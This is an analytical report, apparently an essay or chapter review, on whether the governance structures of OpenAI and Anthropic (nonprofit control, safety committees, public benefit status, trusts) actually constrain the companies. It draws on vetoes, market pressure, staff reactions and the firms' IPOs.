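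Weissman expected the Foundation to leave its power over the company "dormant". He wrote in October 2025 that there was "no evidence whatsoever" that the nonprofit had controlled the company since the board crisis of November 2023. That claim is now too strong, because Zico Kolter has testified that the nonprofit's safety committee formally asked for a delay twice. Both requests probably came after the crisis, since the committee's authority dates from September 2024.

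A more general reply to Weissman is that managers who expect the committee to refuse a risky release may change their plans before asking. The committee's power would then work without anyone seeing it used. But a power that managers ignore would leave the same public record, so the number of vetoes can't settle the argument. Internal documents could settle it, for example by showing that staff redesigned a release because they thought the committee would object. No such documents from OpenAI have become public, and the staff who continued testing after warning signs in the summer of 2026 do not seem to have worried much about the committee's reaction.

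The Foundation also has a financial reason not to halt a release. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026. If halting a release cut OpenAI's value by 5 percent, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion on paper, ten times what it planned to spend in a year. Weissman asked whether anyone could imagine the Foundation choosing a strategy that contradicted OpenAI's business interests. Kolter's two delays suggest that this can happen on a small scale, though nobody outside the company knows what they cost.

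OpenAI's nonprofit used its greatest power once, when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the board's defeat to equity. A sale of employees' shares that closed in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. After the dismissal, outside investors began withdrawing from employee share sales and considered writing their stakes down to zero. Microsoft, which supplied the computers OpenAI depended on, promised jobs to all of OpenAI's staff. The directors could have been left with legal authority over a company that had lost nearly everything.

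The chapter acknowledges that this account is partly speculation, and employees may have had other reasons to support Altman. Still, the 2023 crisis suggests that asking whether the people who hold a power could withstand the backlash from using it is a better test of safeguards than counting vetoes. They would need their own staff and advisers, and a way to keep the company running while employees and suppliers threatened to leave. The 2025 agreement entitles the Foundation to resources from the company but does little to address the risk of a staff revolt.

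Weissman went further and argued that unused control is harmful. He expected the Foundation, which outranks the shareholders, always to side with management. That would protect executives from shareholders who might otherwise replace them. This is a fair worry about incompetent or self-interested executives. The objection is weaker on safety, since shareholders would usually press for more profit, and a board that can ignore them has more freedom to be careful.

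### Whether structure changes conduct

Lévesque's report for the AI Now Institute, published on November 19, 2026, is the most direct attempt to answer this question. Part I describes how Alphabet (Google DeepMind's parent), OpenAI and Anthropic are organized, and Part II examines what they have done. Each company says it wants to benefit humanity, but their legal forms differ and OpenAI's has changed over time, so Lévesque can compare the companies with one another and OpenAI with its earlier self.

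She found that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favor of their financial interest. Some of the best-known reversals fit this pattern. Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons, OpenAI removed its profit caps, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally. These companies had very different legal forms, but each faced competitors and needed vast amounts of computing power.

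Founders who choose an elaborate mission safeguard probably care more about the mission than those who don't, so their companies should behave better even if the safeguard does nothing. If the comparison shows that they behave no better, that is evidence against the safeguard. But the comparison can't show how Anthropic would have behaved as an ordinary corporation under the same pressure. It might have dropped its pause commitment two years earlier. OpenAI's changes over time are also hard to interpret, because its need for money grew along with its legal complexity, and it had operated under its present structure for barely a year when the report came out.

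Her conclusion that companies resolve *any* tension in favor of money is also too sweeping. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Google, by contrast, agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful government purpose. Anthropic, which has a mission safeguard, therefore accepted a commercial risk that Google, an ordinary corporation, avoided.

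It is harder to show that the safeguard made the difference. Anthropic's founders may simply have believed in the restrictions, or thought that customers and employees would admire them. An ordinary company could also have refused the Pentagon, because courts rarely second-guess directors' business decisions. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that many scholars consider PBC status nearly redundant for this reason. The Future of Life Institute's governance grades, which put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and OpenAI slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, have the same problem, because good intentions could explain both a company's structure and its grade.

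Research on older companies gives a little more reason to trust corporate structure as a safeguard. Foundations own or control many large businesses in Europe, and the chapter reports that these businesses have done relatively well financially. Studies also suggest that keeping a foundation's directors somewhat separate from the company's managers helps prevent profit from becoming the main goal. Other studies find that such companies do best when the foundation's directors feel like owners. OpenAI's overlapping boards may produce that feeling, but they reduce the separation. None of these findings concerns a company that must raise tens of billions of dollars to keep up with its rivals.

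Events since 2025 have supported parts of the chapter's theory. Broadcom, for instance, supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it money to pay for that equipment, and in November 2026 bought about $1 billion of its stock, according to Zinner. That makes Broadcom a clear superstakeholder, even if it has not pressed Anthropic to take risks. But OpenAI's recapitalization contradicts the chapter's claim that the threat from traditional shareholders was "virtually nonexistent". Outside investors such as SoftBank set the deadlines and demanded ordinary shares. Microsoft, both an investor and a supplier, could have blocked the deal but agreed to it in return for new contract terms and a stake in the new company.

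Some critics think these structures do harm. Marquis calls the use of PBCs in AI a "wildly successful form of ethics-washing" that helps companies avoid closer oversight. Senator Coons's statement gives this claim some support, because in it he treats a change in corporate governance as protection from dangerous technology. The states' behavior does not support it, since California passed a safety law for large AI developers a month before the recapitalization closed and sued OpenAI a year after it closed.

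Few of the critics would abolish mission safeguards while waiting for better laws, so the practical disagreement is over how much to rely on them. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) talked with Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor who studies unequal voting rights and companies' duties to people other than shareholders, about what could make a commitment to safety last when it was in "stark tension with profit". OpenAI and Anthropic have each given up commitments under that kind of tension, and neither has publicly shown that its board would stop a major product for the sake of safety.

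### Researchers, staff and donors

Nobody seems to have published a survey of AI safety researchers, lab employees or donors on whether the restructuring changed their confidence in corporate safeguards. The available evidence is a few public acts by people who felt strongly enough to take a position.

*Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reported that in April 2025 more than 30 experts, nine of them former OpenAI employees, urged the two attorneys general to intervene against the original plan. They evidently thought nonprofit control was worth saving, even after the 2023 board had failed to uphold its decision. The campaign behind the letter, Not For Private Gain, was cautiously hopeful in November 2025 and wrote that it wanted OpenAI's conduct to prove its concerns unnecessary. Ten months later it gave OpenAI's compliance a mixed review, which is the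 closest thing to a recorded loss of confidence.

Two career moves in September 2026 suggest different levels of confidence in the safeguards. Paul Christiano, who had left Anthropic's trust in 2024, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, which suggests that he thought a director could achieve something there. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic that same month with a public warning that AI's makers were moving fast and irresponsibly. Coxon's complaint was about the industry's pace, but he had worked under the two most elaborate mission safeguards in AI, and they had evidently not reassured him.

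Elon Musk is the only major donor to OpenAI whose reaction is well documented, and he owned a competitor when he sued. It is unknown whether other donors have become more reluctant to fund nonprofit labs or started attaching written conditions to their gifts.

### What investors' money can show

In November 2026 Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public, despite the warnings in its filing about its corporate structure. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* had suggested that its status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to value the stock at a discount. Any such discount was too small to prevent a successful sale, and the shares closed on November 20 at about 7 percent above the offer price.

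One explanation is that investors take the safeguards seriously and are willing to pay for them. They may even think that a more careful company is less likely to suffer a ruinous accident or lawsuit. The other explanation is that they don't believe the safeguards will ever cost them much.

The share price doesn't show which of these explanations is right. One investor might be certain that Anthropic's trust will use its influence, at a cost of 1 percent of the company's value. Another might think the trust could cost the company 20 percent but see only a one-in-20 chance that it will act. Both should value the company 1 percent lower, a discount of $15 billion if it would otherwise be worth $1.5 trillion, even though the second investor has little confidence in the safeguard.

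Many buyers may not have considered the trust at all. Axios expected most large institutions to spread their money across all the big AI companies, whatever their differences. Suppliers had business reasons to buy. Google's purchase brought Anthropic about $10 billion in cash, but Zinner found that it also halved the $20 billion that Anthropic could ask Google for later. Some of the apparent new enthusiasm was therefore money Google had already offered on other terms.

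OpenAI's investors objected to the profit caps but accepted the nonprofit's power over the board, which would cost them money only if the nonprofit used it. Anthropic never asked its public investors to accept a profit cap, so its successful sale does not show that the market would tolerate one.

A delayed product would reveal more about investors' confidence in corporate safeguards. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. If Anthropic's directors delayed an important model for safety reasons and the shares barely moved, investors had probably expected such a delay. A steep fall would suggest that they had never believed it would happen, although they might also have taken the delay as a sign that the model was worse than they had thought.

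Anthropic may face this choice while it is still losing money. It had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to a filing cited by Lévesque. In *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), the Irish Times expected the company to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience.

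### OpenAI's own listing

OpenAI has not yet put its structure to the same test. It announced its confidential IPO filing on June 8, 2026, a week after Anthropic's, but said that it had not decided on timing and that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. In early November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

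Altman told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public", and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so. If safety was the main reason for the delay, OpenAI put off a very large sale of shares partly because of its mission. But an analyst quoted by O'Brien had described the company as at a "precarious moment", losing ground to Google and Anthropic, and Garfinkle wondered whether the industry found it easier to discuss apocalyptic fears than present concerns. Altman did not attribute the decision to the Foundation's board, so the delay is not evidence that nonprofit control works.

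As of early December 2026, OpenAI had not published its filing, so there was no public account of how a listing would affect the Foundation's powers. The company will have to publish the filing before it sells shares. Investors and campaigners can then check whether the Foundation's Class N stock keeps the sole right to appoint directors, whether that right can expire, and whether other shareholders can still remove directors by a two-thirds vote. OpenAI will probably also have to disclose the size of the Foundation's warrant, because buyers need to know how many new shares could dilute their own.
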